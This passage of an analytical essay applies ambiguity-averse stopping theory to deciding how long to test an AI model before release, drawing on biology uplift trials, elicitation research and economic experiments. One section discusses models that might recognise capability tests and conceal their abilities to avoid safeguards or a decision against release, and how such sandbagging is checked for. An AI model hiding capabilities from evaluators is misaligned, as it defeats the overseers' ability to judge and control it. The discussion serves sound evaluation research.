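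A high score on written questions about virology is weaker evidence, because a model can answer them well and still be little help to a novice in the lab. Suppose that safe models also set off this alarm, but at a tenth of the rate of dangerous ones. One alarm then multiplies everyone's odds of danger by 10. In the wide set, the least worried colleague goes from 1 to 9.2 percent and the most worried from 50 to 91 percent. Release and withholding break even at 9.1 percent, so if testing had to end there, the least worried colleague would be almost indifferent and the most worried would firmly favour withholding. The width of disagreement, Δ, is still 4.6, whereas a conclusive finding would have ended the dispute. Each month without an alarm also lowers each colleague's logit by slightly less, 0.9 instead of 1.

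### Evidence that can point either way

Results from most benchmarks and human trials only suggest that a model is dangerous or safe, and later results can point the other way. Auster and colleagues represent such evidence as a diffusion, a continuous random walk with a trend. Everyone's log-odds of danger rise at an average rate of ψ²/2 if the model is dangerous and fall at the same rate if it is safe, where ψ measures the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

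The test on which dangerous models solve 60 percent of items and safe ones 40 percent behaves almost like this. Each item moves the log-odds up or down by 0.41, and on average by 0.08 toward the truth. Every colleague's log-odds move by the same amount, so Δ again does not change. At that average rate, it takes about 57 items to move anyone's log-odds by 4.6, the distance between the two ends of the wide set.

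Overlong testing is a milder problem in this version than in the baseline, but Auster et al. show that, while testing continues, the tester's plan is not the best plan under any prior in the set. Every colleague, if in sole charge, would do something different from what the company is doing, whereas in the baseline the colleague with the highest prior agrees with the last stretch of testing.

Random stopping also still occurs if disagreement is wide and testing is cheap. In the case that Auster and colleagues solve, where both mistakes are equally bad, a tester whose set of probabilities leans slightly toward safety sometimes stops and withholds the model, while one whose set leans slightly toward danger sometimes stops and releases it. The tester does this to hedge against a long search, because if the evidence leans toward safety but the model is dangerous, the evidence will take a long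 time to reverse. A release committee would have great trouble defending these random decisions, since each goes against the balance of the evidence.

### A slow trial with a mixed result

The laboratory trial whose results surprised many forecasters is a good example of two-sided evidence and of how much effort it can take to gather. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, alongside the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

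Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks. How far this result should lower the odds of danger depends on how much help counts as dangerous. Given nine completions in all, the chance that exactly four come from the AI group is 25 percent if AI makes no difference, 11 percent if it doubles the odds of completing the tasks, and 4 percent if it triples them. If a dangerous model is one that triples those odds, the result divides the odds of danger by about 6, as much as 1.8 months of clean testing does in the running example. If doubling them is enough, the result divides the odds of danger by 2.4, as much as 0.9 months of clean testing does.

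Other results from the same trial point the opposite way. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. That gap is about four times as likely if AI doubles the odds of success as if it has no effect. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues ran a pooled analysis, which estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer who hadn't decided beforehand which outcome defines danger could use this trial to argue for either action. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance, which guards against that.

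Together the participants spent about 23,000 hours in the laboratory, yet the trial was too small. Its planners had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It was also slow. The sessions ended in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

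Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make the real task harder. But better-trained users might have got more help from the models. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

### If tests could prove safety

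The baseline has no test that can prove a model safe. Auster and colleagues add one, and let the tester divide each month's effort between looking for proof of danger and looking for proof of safety. With an even split, proof arrives at rate λ/2 whether the model is dangerous or safe. The search therefore takes 2/λ months on average, with an expected loss of 2c/λ. In the running example, these are two months and 0.10. Finding nothing is equally likely in either case, so it leaves any prior unchanged, and the tester continues until proof arrives.

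If the two mistakes are equally bad and testing uses few resources, the worst-case tester splits effort this way whenever its set of probabilities includes one half, while a single-prior tester does so only if its prior is exactly one half. The tester may search for a long time but never has to act on a guess. Even in the running example, where one mistake is worse than the other, the expected loss is 0.10, half that of the best committed plan when only danger can be proved.

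If tests could prove only safety, the problem would be the reverse of the baseline. Each month without proof would make danger more likely, and a single-prior tester would eventually stop testing and withhold the model. In the running example, the tester stops when the probability that the model is safe falls to c/(λB), or 5 percent. The colleague with the 50 percent prior of danger would reach that point after 2.9 months, and the colleague with the 1 percent prior after 7.5 months.

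The worst-case tester follows the more hopeful colleague and searches for up to 7.5 months. A random early stop now means withholding the model, instead of releasing it as in the baseline. Applying the theorem to the wide set gives 1.4 months of uninterrupted testing, followed by 3.6 months in which the tester may withhold the model at any moment, at a monthly rate that falls from 20 percent to 13 percent. If no proof of safety arrives, the total chance of withholding the model in that period is 46 percent, compared with a 2.6 percent chance of early release in the baseline. The rate is higher because the penalty is 1 for wrongly withholding a model and 10 for wrongly releasing one, and a smaller penalty needs a larger probability to balance the loss from a long search.

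It is hard to think of a capability test that proves safety in this strong sense. The nearest thing in practice is the "inability case" described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The company defines the level of capability at which misuse could occur and matches it to a score on a set of tasks. If a model scores lower, the company argues that the model cannot cause the harm. Shah and colleagues add that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did, so a low score supports the argument without proving it.

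### Dangerous models that testing never exposes

Suppose that a share s of dangerous models would pass the tests however long testing went on. After t clean months, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by

s + (1 − s)e^(−λt),

which is the chance that a dangerous model has shown no sign of danger for that long. The exponential term dies away, but s remains. Endless clean testing therefore takes a prior p down to

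ps / (ps + 1 − p)

and no further. The table shows what this does to the wide set.

| Clean months | Tests never expose 5% of dangerous models | Tests never expose 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% to 50% | 1% to 50% |
| 1 | 0.40% to 29% | 0.50% to 33% |
| 3 | 0.10% to 8.9% | 0.24% to 19% |
| 5 | 0.06% to 5.3% | 0.21% to 17% |
| No limit | 0.05% to 4.8% | 0.20% to 17% |

When s is 0.2, the set ends up on both sides of 9.1 percent, the point at which release and withholding break even. The most worried colleague would withhold the model even after any number of clean months, so they would skip testing and withhold it at once. The least worried colleague would test for two weeks and release. Testing cannot bring these two to agree. In the baseline, both would release after enough clean months, and they differed only over how long to test.

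Testing is worth doing, in the view of the most worried colleague, only if the share of dangerous models that the tests would never expose, s, is below about 6 percent. The limit is lower when releasing a dangerous model would be worse relative to withholding a safe one. If it were 1,000 times as bad and s were 20 percent, clean test results could never justify release to anyone who initially put the probability of danger above 0.5 percent.

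Worst-case planning doesn't resolve the dispute either. With s at 0.2, the best plan the tester could commit to on the first day is to choose at random between two options. With a probability of about two in three, the tester withholds the model immediately. Otherwise, the tester runs tests for up to four months and releases the model if nothing turns up. The plan's expected loss is 0.74 in both states, compared with 0.21 when s is zero. A tester who wasn't bound by the plan would abandon it before releasing the model. After four clean months, updating the highest prior would still give an 18 percent chance of danger, so release would have a worst-case expected loss of 1.8, while withholding could lose at most 1.

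A hidden share is the extreme case of not knowing λ. Suppose instead that testing exposes half of dangerous models at a rate of 1 a month and the other half at 0.2. The longer testing finds nothing, the more likely it is that the company's model, if it is dangerous, belongs to the slower half. After 5.3 months of clean tests, the most worried colleague would still see a 15 percent chance that the model is dangerous, compared with 0.5 percent in the baseline.

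Colleagues who initially agree about a model's danger can end up disagreeing because they hold different views of the tests. Two people might both start with a 10 percent probability that the model is dangerous, but one thinks testing eventually exposes every dangerous model, while the other thinks it never exposes 20 percent of them (s = 0.2). After five months of tests that find no danger, the first person's probability is 0.07 percent and the second's is 2.2 percent. This disagreement cannot arise in Auster and colleagues' baseline, where the tester is uncertain about the prior but not about λ.

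### How much tests miss

Nobody has measured s, and 0.2 is only an illustration. But there is good evidence that ordinary tests understate what models can do, and that the shortfall depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They let the models read and write 10 to 1,000 times as much text per attempt as the benchmarks usually allow, and submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, but less on other benchmarks. Newer models generally scored higher when the text limit was large, so a test with a fixed limit may underestimate each new generation by more. The researchers deliberately used simple techniques, so a determined attacker could probably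 do better.

This means λ depends partly on spending. If a month of testing on a large budget reveals a capability that a month on a small budget would miss, that capability belongs to the hidden share at the smaller budget. Other comparisons suggest these effects can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did.

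Elicitation techniques also keep improving after a model is released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If the developer has published the model's weights, outsiders can apply newer techniques to it. So s should count all the dangerous models whose capability anyone might draw out later, a larger group than those whose capability the best testers would miss today.

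A model might also hide what it can do. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could recognise attempts to elicit its capabilities and conceal them to avoid further safeguards or a decision against release. This possibility is a reason for concern, but it does not show how often such concealment happens. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that longer testing might not help, because some concealed capabilities cannot be detected by any test that only observes how the unchanged model behaves. Altering the model can sometimes expose them, and often has in experiments with deliberately concealed capabilities. Where this works, it lowers s in a way that more months of the same tests could not.

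Direct checks for deliberate underperformance have had fairly reassuring results, at least for older models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) included such a check in its assessment of deception and scheming. It placed most of the models in its lowest risk zone for this category and several reasoning models in the middle one. However, a model that concealed its abilities well enough might pass this check too. The paper also could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the middle zone for biological and chemical risks, so even a broad set of tests may not settle whether a model is dangerous.

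If more capable models recognise tests more easily, s will probably be highest for the models most likely to be dangerous. A company could not then use its detection record on earlier models as a guide to the next one.

### Precise scores and release decisions

Some capability testing already has a formal stopping rule, but it determines when to end a benchmark, not when to end testing before a release. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, free software from the UK AI Security Institute that applies such a rule. After each batch of trials, it calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability, by default 97 percent. It stops the benchmark when the interval is narrower than a width the user chooses, such as five percentage points. It can also stop if the interval is no longer shrinking appreciably.

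Pilditch tested the software in nine settings, pairing each of three types of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, with ten attempts at each. The software would have cut the number of trials by 57 to 97 percent while changing the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a model rarely succeeds at a task, a short run of failures can be mistaken for proof that it can't do the task. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so it needs far more data to stop. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger this adjustment. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65 percent. The software stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7 percent without the adjustment, compared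 with 910 trials and an estimate of 0.8 percent with it.

Even so, a precise score is not a reason to release a model. The width of an interval doesn't depend on H, B or anyone's prior, so the rule would stop at the same moment for a spelling test and a weapons knowledge test. The rule can also be far too slow for a release decision. Wald's test needs 37 items on average to distinguish a 60 percent success rate from a 40 percent one, but measuring the 60 percent rate to within a five-point interval takes about 1,800.

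It can also stop too soon. An AI model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 40 percent chance of failing 910 trials in a row, but someone who could make 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The software's statistical model for pass-or-fail benchmarks does not allow an item's success rate below 0.25 percent, so it can't distinguish this AI model from one that never succeeds. Narrow intervals can also miss the true rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain it 94 percent of the time did so about 80 percent of the time.

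None of this is a fault in the software. Pilditch distinguishes rules that aim at precision from rules that decide between hypotheses, and places optstop in the first group. But a developer might wrongly treat a narrow interval as a sign that it has tested enough to release. The interval describes how well the model does on these items with this much elicitation, and repeating the items cannot reveal a capability that they fail to elicit.

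Pilditch suggests spending the saved computing power where uncertainty and relevance to safety are greatest. For a company with the wide set, that probably means stronger elicitation. Making the same tests cheaper would lower c, but if s were 0.2, the most worried colleague would still see a 17 percent chance that the model is dangerous after endless clean testing. If better elicitation cut s to 0.05, that colleague would be willing to test for up to 5.2 months and then release the model, instead of withholding it on the first day.

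## Other ways to decide when the prior is disputed

Better tests can narrow a dispute about danger, but a company still needs a rule for deciding while the dispute lasts. Auster and colleagues judge a plan by its worst case over the prior set (the maxmin rule) and update each prior separately (prior-by-prior updating). Other theorists have changed the decision rule, the updating method, or both. The prediction of late release still holds under several of these changes, but the prediction of random early release holds under very few.

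### Enlarging the set of priors

A tester who plans for the worst case abandons plans because the least favourable prior changes as testing proceeds. Epstein and Ji prevent this by adding beliefs to the set. They add every belief that combines one member's probabilities for the next moment with another member's updated probabilities for what follows. Economists call a set that contains all such combinations rectangular. In a rectangular set, the belief that is the worst case for the whole plan stays the worst case at every later date, so the plan that looks best on the first day still looks best later.

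In Epstein and Ji's version of Wald's problem, the evidence is noisy and can point either way. The best plan has two fixed boundaries. In the AI version, the tester releases the model when the highest probability of danger falls to the lower boundary, withholds it when the lowest probability rises to the upper boundary, and otherwise keeps testing. The tester never decides at random. Epstein and Ji prove that when the two mistakes are equally bad, these boundaries are closer together than those of a tester with a single prior, and they conjecture that this also holds in other cases.

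If every tester with a single prior from the disputed set would stop and take the same action, a tester who plans for the worst case across the set does too. But the worst-case tester may also stop when the most worried single-prior tester would continue, because worst-case planning makes further tests look less informative. When the results lean toward safety, the worst-case tester plans with the highest prior probability of danger, under which later results are more likely to reverse the trend.

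A tester with a set of priors can stop even when a tester holding any single prior in the set would continue. Epstein and Ji show this with a version of Ellsberg's bet in which the player can watch a noisy signal before choosing. The unknown urn is either 62.5 or 37.5 percent red, and each unit of time costs 1 percent of the prize. A player whose probability for the redder mix ranges from 48 to 52 percent watches the signal, but one whose probability ranges from 47.5 to 52.5 percent bets on the known urn at once. According to their formulas, a player with a single prior anywhere between about 45 and 55 percent would watch. Until the range is wide enough to make the player bet at once, widening it makes the player watch longer, so this model too can produce either long learning or none.

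That refusal depends on the known urn, an option whose value nobody disputes. Epstein and Ji say that the same refusal may occur with only two actions. But when the two mistakes are equally bad, their formulas imply that the tester keeps testing until at least one tester with a single prior from the set would stop.

The same construction also applies to the running example, where only danger can be proved. With the wide set of priors, 1 to 50 percent, the tester releases after 5.3 clean months, as the naive tester does, and never draws lots. The tester would shelve the model untested only if its chance of being safe, under the highest prior of danger, were below about 1 in 900,000.

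On the first day, this tester puts the plan's worst-case loss at 0.31, although no colleague puts the loss above 0.26. The tester's figure is higher because it combines the 1 percent colleague's expectation of a long search that finds nothing with the 50 percent colleague's fear about the release that follows.

The enlarged set therefore contains beliefs that nobody holds. One combines the 1 percent colleague's view of whether the first month of testing will find anything with the other colleague's updated probability, after a clean month, that the model is dangerous, which is 27 percent. Someone with this belief would think a dangerous model had a 98 percent chance of getting through the first month undetected, although everyone at the company agrees that the chance is 37 percent.

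Epstein and Ji doubt that inconsistent plans should be recommended, even to a sophisticated tester. They see no reason to advise someone to adopt a rule that produces such plans and then act strategically against their later selves.

Auster and colleagues reply that the rectangular approach assumes the inconsistency away, whereas they want to know how it affects behaviour. Inconsistent plans are common, and *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* gives the example of a smoker who always plans to quit tomorrow. Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, write that combining time consistency with Bayesian learning is hard and severely restricts the set of priors. For example, the set can't consist of just a few people's priors.

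The approach of Auster and colleagues seems better for predicting what companies do, because it uses only beliefs that someone at the company holds. Epstein and Ji's objection is stronger for deciding what a company should do, unless the company can bind itself to a release date, which requires no invented beliefs.

### Discarding priors as results come in

Unlike prior-by-prior updating, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the results the highest probability. In the running example, this is always the lowest prior, because a model that is probably safe will probably pass. As Auster and colleagues point out, the rule discards all the other priors after the first instant of clean testing.

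This leaves a tester with a single prior of 1 percent, who releases after 0.7 months. The tester no longer tests for too long, but a dangerous model now has a 50 percent chance of being released undetected. A tester who foresaw this on the first day and could not choose at random would shelve the model without testing it, because testing and then releasing after 0.7 months has a worst-case expected loss of 2.5, compared with 0.99 for shelving.

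This seems a poor way to settle a dispute. Before the first day of testing, the least worried colleague would put the probability of a clean result at 99.97 percent, and the most worried would put it at 98.4 percent. After a clean result, the company would ignore the most worried colleague entirely because their forecast was slightly worse.

*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) proposes a partial version. It shrinks the set of priors toward those that best predicted the results, then applies Bayes' rule to the priors that remain. The amount of shrinking represents how willing the decision maker is to discard priors. No shrinking gives prior-by-prior updating, and complete shrinking gives maximum-likelihood updating.

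If the company shrinks the wide set halfway toward its lowest prior, the highest prior falls from 50 to 25.5 percent, and a naive tester releases after 4.2 months instead of 5.3. If it shrinks the set by nine-tenths, the highest prior falls to 5.9 percent and the tester releases after 2.5 months. These times assume that the company always starts from the original set. If it shrank the set again after every test, only the lowest prior would soon be left. Auster and colleagues leave open how such rules would affect a sophisticated tester, so it is unclear whether that tester would still release at random.

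### Milder aversion to disagreement

A company can also take disagreement about the prior into account without planning only for the worst one. In the smooth model of ambiguity aversion, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, the decision maker gives each prior a weight, calculates a plan's expected loss under each one, and counts large expected losses more than proportionally. With no ambiguity aversion, the model averages the priors by weight, and as aversion grows without limit, it approaches the maxmin rule.

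Bäuerle and Rieder (2019) prove in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* that, in one version of this model, the best plan is one that an ordinary Bayesian with a more pessimistic prior would follow, and that it doesn't require randomizing. In their example, a statistician has to decide whether a success rate is one third or two thirds. Each observation adds a loss of 1, and a mistake adds a loss of 10. A moderately ambiguity-averse statistician who gives the lower rate a 10 percent probability plans as if that probability were 23.2 percent. The adjustment doesn't change the plan here, because an observation is worthwhile only when the probability is between 43 and 57 percent.

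In the running example, suppose one colleague has a prior of 1 percent, another has 50 percent, and the company weights them equally. With no aversion, it releases after 4.2 months. If it can commit on the first day to a release date, even extreme aversion moves the release only to 4.1 months.

If the company instead reconsiders the plan every day, stronger aversion delays release, from 4.2 months toward 5.3. On the first day, the two colleagues expect similar losses from the plan, so aversion makes little difference. By the planned release date, the more worried colleague expects a much larger loss from release than the other does, and the smooth model gives that colleague more weight. Testing can therefore overrun the plan under the smooth model as well as under the maxmin rule.

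Mazzon and Tankov avoid the problem by assuming that the decision maker commits to a plan at the start. The alternative is a game between the decision maker's successive selves, which they consider difficult to work with in continuous time. So whether a sophisticated tester with smooth aversion would stop early is still open.

Aversion can make people act sooner instead of waiting. In one of Mazzon and Tankov's examples, an investor doesn't know whether a stock's expected annual return is −5, 5 or 15 percent and learns by watching its price. Greater aversion makes the investor sell sooner, because holding the stock exposes them to the worst scenario. An AI developer takes on that exposure by releasing the model.

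Plain averaging avoids these complications if the company averages once, because it then keeps to its planned release date of 4.2 months. But if the colleagues update separately and the company takes a new half-and-half average every day, it releases at 4.6 months, slightly later than planned.

### Minimax regret when evidence is costly

A rule can also avoid priors altogether. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) considers a planner who has one study of a policy and can adopt the policy, reject it or pay for a follow-up study before deciding. The planner minimises the largest expected regret, which includes the cost of the follow-up.

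Under the best rule, the planner adopts the policy if the estimated benefit is more than a certain number of standard errors above zero, rejects it if the estimate is more than the same number below zero, and otherwise runs the follow-up. This threshold falls as the follow-up becomes more expensive, and the planner never chooses at random.

The usual standard for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors, is very demanding. If the follow-up study would be as precise as the first, that standard is right only when the follow-up costs 0.15 percent of the first study's standard error, with both measured in units of the policy's benefit.

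Epanomeritakis and Viviano recommend that researchers report the break-even cost of a follow-up study, below which the study is worth doing. They calculated it for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout. The median was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000, because a few programmes with inconclusive evidence accounted for most of the value of further research. If a follow-up cost $500,000, it would be worth doing for only three of the 42. An AI developer whose staff can't agree on a prior could likewise calculate the break-even cost of another month of testing.

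The rule assumes that the planner commits to it in advance, as in a preregistered trial. Epanomeritakis and Viviano note that the rule is also the best one under a single least favourable prior. A planner who adopted that prior and updated it normally would have no reason to depart from the rule later.

In the running example, the least favourable prior is 24 percent. A company that wrote this number into its procedures and updated only that number would follow the best committed plan, which is to release after 4.1 clean months. But the 24 percent comes from the losses and the detection rate, not from evidence about the model. If releasing a dangerous model were 100 times as harmful, the number would fall to about 13 percent, which would make no sense if it were a forecast.

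A company that partly trusts its average prior can also compromise between the Bayesian and minimax thresholds. Epanomeritakis and Viviano show how to give some weight to each when priors are symmetric around zero benefit. With equal weights, the company gets at least half the Bayesian rule's improvement in average regret and accepts at most half its extra worst-case regret.

### Random stopping without inconsistent plans

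Random stopping can also arise without a conflict between present and later selves. In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) study a shopper who visits stores one at a time without knowing the distribution of prices. They look for a rule that guarantees the largest possible share of the best achievable payoff, under every prior and whatever the shopper has seen so far. Any such rule involves randomising, because the shopper can't tell whether better offers are coming, and either stopping or continuing for certain could be a mistake. The guarantee holds at every stage, so the shopper has no reason to abandon the rule.

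If each store's offer can only be good or bad, the shopper can secure at least half of the best achievable payoff, or at least a quarter if offers are unrestricted. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk suggest that a chief executive could use such a rule to satisfy a board whose members have different priors, which is close to a release committee's situation.

However, a shopper who follows this rule learns nothing about the price distribution from earlier visits, because there is always some prior under which those visits are uninformative. A committee that reasoned this way would give no weight to months of clean testing. The guarantee is probably too broad to be useful when everyone agrees that clean tests are at least some evidence of safety.

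### The case against worst-case planning

The most common practical complaint about worst-case testing is that the most extreme priors have too much influence. Suppose 50 staff put the probability of danger at 1 percent, another 50 put it at 50 percent, and a new colleague puts it at 90 percent. If the company takes the ordinary average, the newcomer delays release by about a day. If a naive worst-case tester considers the newcomer's prior defensible, the tester releases after 7.5 months instead of 5.3.

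A more fundamental objection is that a worst-case tester may refuse free information. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 6 percent chance of being dangerous, and the company has to decide today. In the running example, the expected loss is 0.60 from releasing the model and 0.94 from withholding it, so the company releases it.

Suppose someone offers a free benchmark, on which the model is equally likely to score high or low. Some staff think that only a model with a high score could be dangerous. Others think that a dangerous model would hide its ability, so only a model with a low score could be dangerous. Whatever the score, one group will then put the probability of danger at 12 percent and the other at zero. The worst-case expected loss becomes 1.2 for release and 1 for withholding, so the company withholds the model after either score. Before anyone sees the score, withholding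 has an expected loss of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for releasing without running the benchmark. A tester who foresees this will refuse the benchmark even though it is free.

Auster and colleagues mention the criticism that prior-by-prior updating can make "all news bad news". This does not affect their baseline, where evidence always settles the question in the same way for everyone. It could matter for capability tests whose results staff interpret in opposite ways.

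Schlag and Zapechelnyuk object that the maxmin rule does as well as possible under only the prior with the lowest payoffs, instead of doing reasonably well under all priors. In their search problem, a shopper following the rule would stop without searching at all. Epanomeritakis and Viviano's example illustrates the flaw Savage saw in maximin. If their planner considered worst-case payoffs instead of regret, it could do no better than never adopting the policy.

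Defenders of worst-case planning have good replies to much of this. Extreme priors matter less to a tester who can commit to a plan. In the example with the newcomer, the best plan to commit to is still to release after 4.1 months. Commitment also removes the reason to refuse the free benchmark, because the company could look at the score and release the model anyway. Epstein and Ji's approach offers another reply. In their urn example, as the cost of watching the signal approaches zero, the player refuses to watch only if the set of priors covers almost every probability.

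Measuring losses as regret answers much of Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's objection. The committed plan in the running example has the same expected loss whether the model is dangerous or safe, so it does not sacrifice one case for the other. Epanomeritakis and Viviano point out that the Bayesian alternative is less attractive when nobody has a credible prior or when a mistaken prior could change the decision.

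Mazzon and Tankov reject the worst-case approach for ordinary investments because investors would miss good opportunities that depend on more favourable scenarios, but they accept that it may be well suited to catastrophic climate risks. Releasing a model that could help cause a pandemic is arguably closer to the climate case. The criticisms are therefore strongest against a company that plans for the worst case, reconsiders its plan every day and cannot bind itself to it, and much weaker against one that measures regret and commits to a release date.

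The table compares the rules. Its dates are for the wide set in the running example. "Long testing" means releasing later than 4.2 months, the date for the ordinary average of the priors. "Open" marks questions that these works do not settle.

| Rule | Time-consistent? | Long testing? | Early stopping? | Random stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, prior-by-prior updating | No | Yes, up to 5.3 months | Yes, if disagreement is wide | Yes, if disagreement is wide |
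| Maxmin, rectangular set | Yes | Yes, 5.3 months | Only if disagreement is extreme | No |
| Maxmin, maximum-likelihood updating | No | No, 0.7 months | Yes | No, once testing starts |
| Maxmin, partial maximum-likelihood updating | No | Depends on how much the set shrinks | Open | Open |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Only with commitment | Yes, without commitment | Open without commitment | Open without commitment |
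| One averaged prior | Yes | No, 4.2 months | No | No |
| Minimax regret with commitment | Only with commitment | No, 4.1 months | No | No |
| A guaranteed share under every prior | Yes | Open | Open | Yes, in the search problem |

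## Experiments on how people stop

No one appears to have tested Auster and colleagues' model directly. Economists have run experiments on related problems, but their results conflict on whether ambiguity makes people wait longer, and none of the experiments was designed to detect random early stopping.

### Paying to learn about an unknown bag

Georgalos and Hey (2019), in the draft *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, tested Epstein and Ji's version of Ellsberg's bet on 114 people, mostly students, at the University of York. The known bag held 50 red and 50 blue tokens. The unknown bag held 65 tokens of one colour and 35 of the other for some participants, and 80 and 20 for the rest. Participants did not know which colour was more common. In each of 20 rounds, they could watch a noisy signal of the more common colour for up to 60 seconds, at 2 or 4 pence a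 second, before choosing a bag and a colour. Only one randomly drawn round counted, and a win in that round paid £10.

Epstein and Ji's theory predicts that people who perceive moderate ambiguity will watch the signal and then bet on the unknown bag, while people who perceive a lot of ambiguity will immediately bet on the known bag. Participants watched in 64 percent of rounds. About 39 percent watched in every round, and 10 percent never watched. When participants didn't watch, they chose the known bag 74 percent of the time. Georgalos and Hey classify 12 percent of participants as extremely ambiguity averse because they seldom watched and usually chose the known bag.

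According to the theory, however, participants should watch most often when the signal is cheap and the unknown bag is very lopsided, because watching is then worth most. Participants in that treatment instead watched least often, in 53 percent of rounds. There were only 25 of them, so this may be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that refusing to watch reveals extreme ambiguity aversion.

Participants bet on the known bag in 14 percent of the rounds in which they had paid for the signal. Epstein and Ji's theory rules this out. A Bayesian would have no reason to do it either, because one colour in the unknown bag would be at least an even bet whatever the signal showed. Georgalos and Hey suggest that the signal sometimes stayed near zero and participants dismissed it as noise. That would explain why participants did this about twice as often with the less lopsided bag. Some may instead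 have changed their plans, as Auster and colleagues' tester does, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from confusion.

Georgalos and Hey also fitted a mixture model, which assigns each participant to one of two theories according to how much evidence they gathered. It assigned 53 percent of participants to Epstein and Ji's theory and 47 percent to the Bayesian one. The estimated set of priors for the first group runs from about 35 to 65 percent (Δ = 1.3), slightly narrower than the modest set.

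The 53 percent figure is weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. The model includes only two explanations, and only Epstein and Ji's allows for unusually long watching, so someone who kept watching out of curiosity would probably count as ambiguity averse. A computer also picked the more common colour at random before each round, so participants could reasonably have assumed even odds, which would leave no ambiguity about the prior.

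### The same pattern without ambiguity

People stop at the wrong time even when they know the prior exactly. *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2021) found that people gather too much information when they should gather little, and too little when they should gather a lot.

According to an earlier draft by Descamps and colleagues, each of 162 students played 80 rounds. A computer chose one of two urns with equal probability, and the participants knew this. One urn held 60 percent black balls and the other 40 percent, so each ball was exactly as informative as an item in the capability test used earlier to illustrate Wald's method. Participants paid for each ball they saw and won 20 Australian dollars for naming the right urn.

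| Price per ball | Average number of balls drawn | Average under the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 9.4 | 19.1 |
| $0.50 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| $1.00 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

Participants responded far too weakly to the price and so lost 10 to 25 percent of what they could have earned. With practice they drew fewer unnecessary balls at the two higher prices, but they didn't improve at the lowest.

The published paper attributes the pattern to Fechner errors, in which a person misjudges the value of each option by a random amount and picks whichever seems better. If someone should draw 19 balls but has a 10 percent chance of stopping by mistake after each one, they will draw 8.6 on average. Someone who should stop after the first ball can only err by drawing more, so errors lengthen that search.

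The earlier draft attributed the result to confirmation bias, with participants giving too much weight to balls that supported what they already believed. Two explanations can fit the same experiment, so the cause still seems uncertain, but neither involves ambiguity.

The York results look similar when compared with a risk-neutral Bayesian who starts at even odds. The last column below shows the results of applying the standard two-threshold rule to the York prices and signals. The calculation ignores the 60-second limit, which would mainly lower the 35-second figure.

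| Price per second | Unknown bag | Average time watched | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | 65 to 35 | 9.7 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 4p | 65 to 35 | 14.9 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2p | 80 to 20 | 17.8 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 4p | 80 to 20 | 14.5 seconds | 20 seconds |

Participants watched for too long in the one treatment that called for a quick decision and too briefly in the other three. Errors can explain all four average watching times, but ambiguity aversion can't explain the three short ones, because under Epstein and Ji's theory anyone who starts watching continues for at least as long as a Bayesian would.

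This is a serious alternative to Auster and colleagues' explanation. Both predict that some people will stop too early and others too late, and that stopping dates will look random. Outsiders who saw only that release dates varied widely couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

The two explanations differ in when early stops should happen. A Fechner error is most likely when stopping and continuing are almost equally good. In the running example, a tester who knows that the prior is 9.1 percent faces an expected loss of 0.91 from releasing on the first day and 0.19 from testing, so a mistaken release is unlikely that day. The two losses get closer as the planned release date approaches, so mistakes should be most common around that date. By contrast, Auster and colleagues' tester with the wide set releases at random only near the start.

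### When stopping brings a sure payoff

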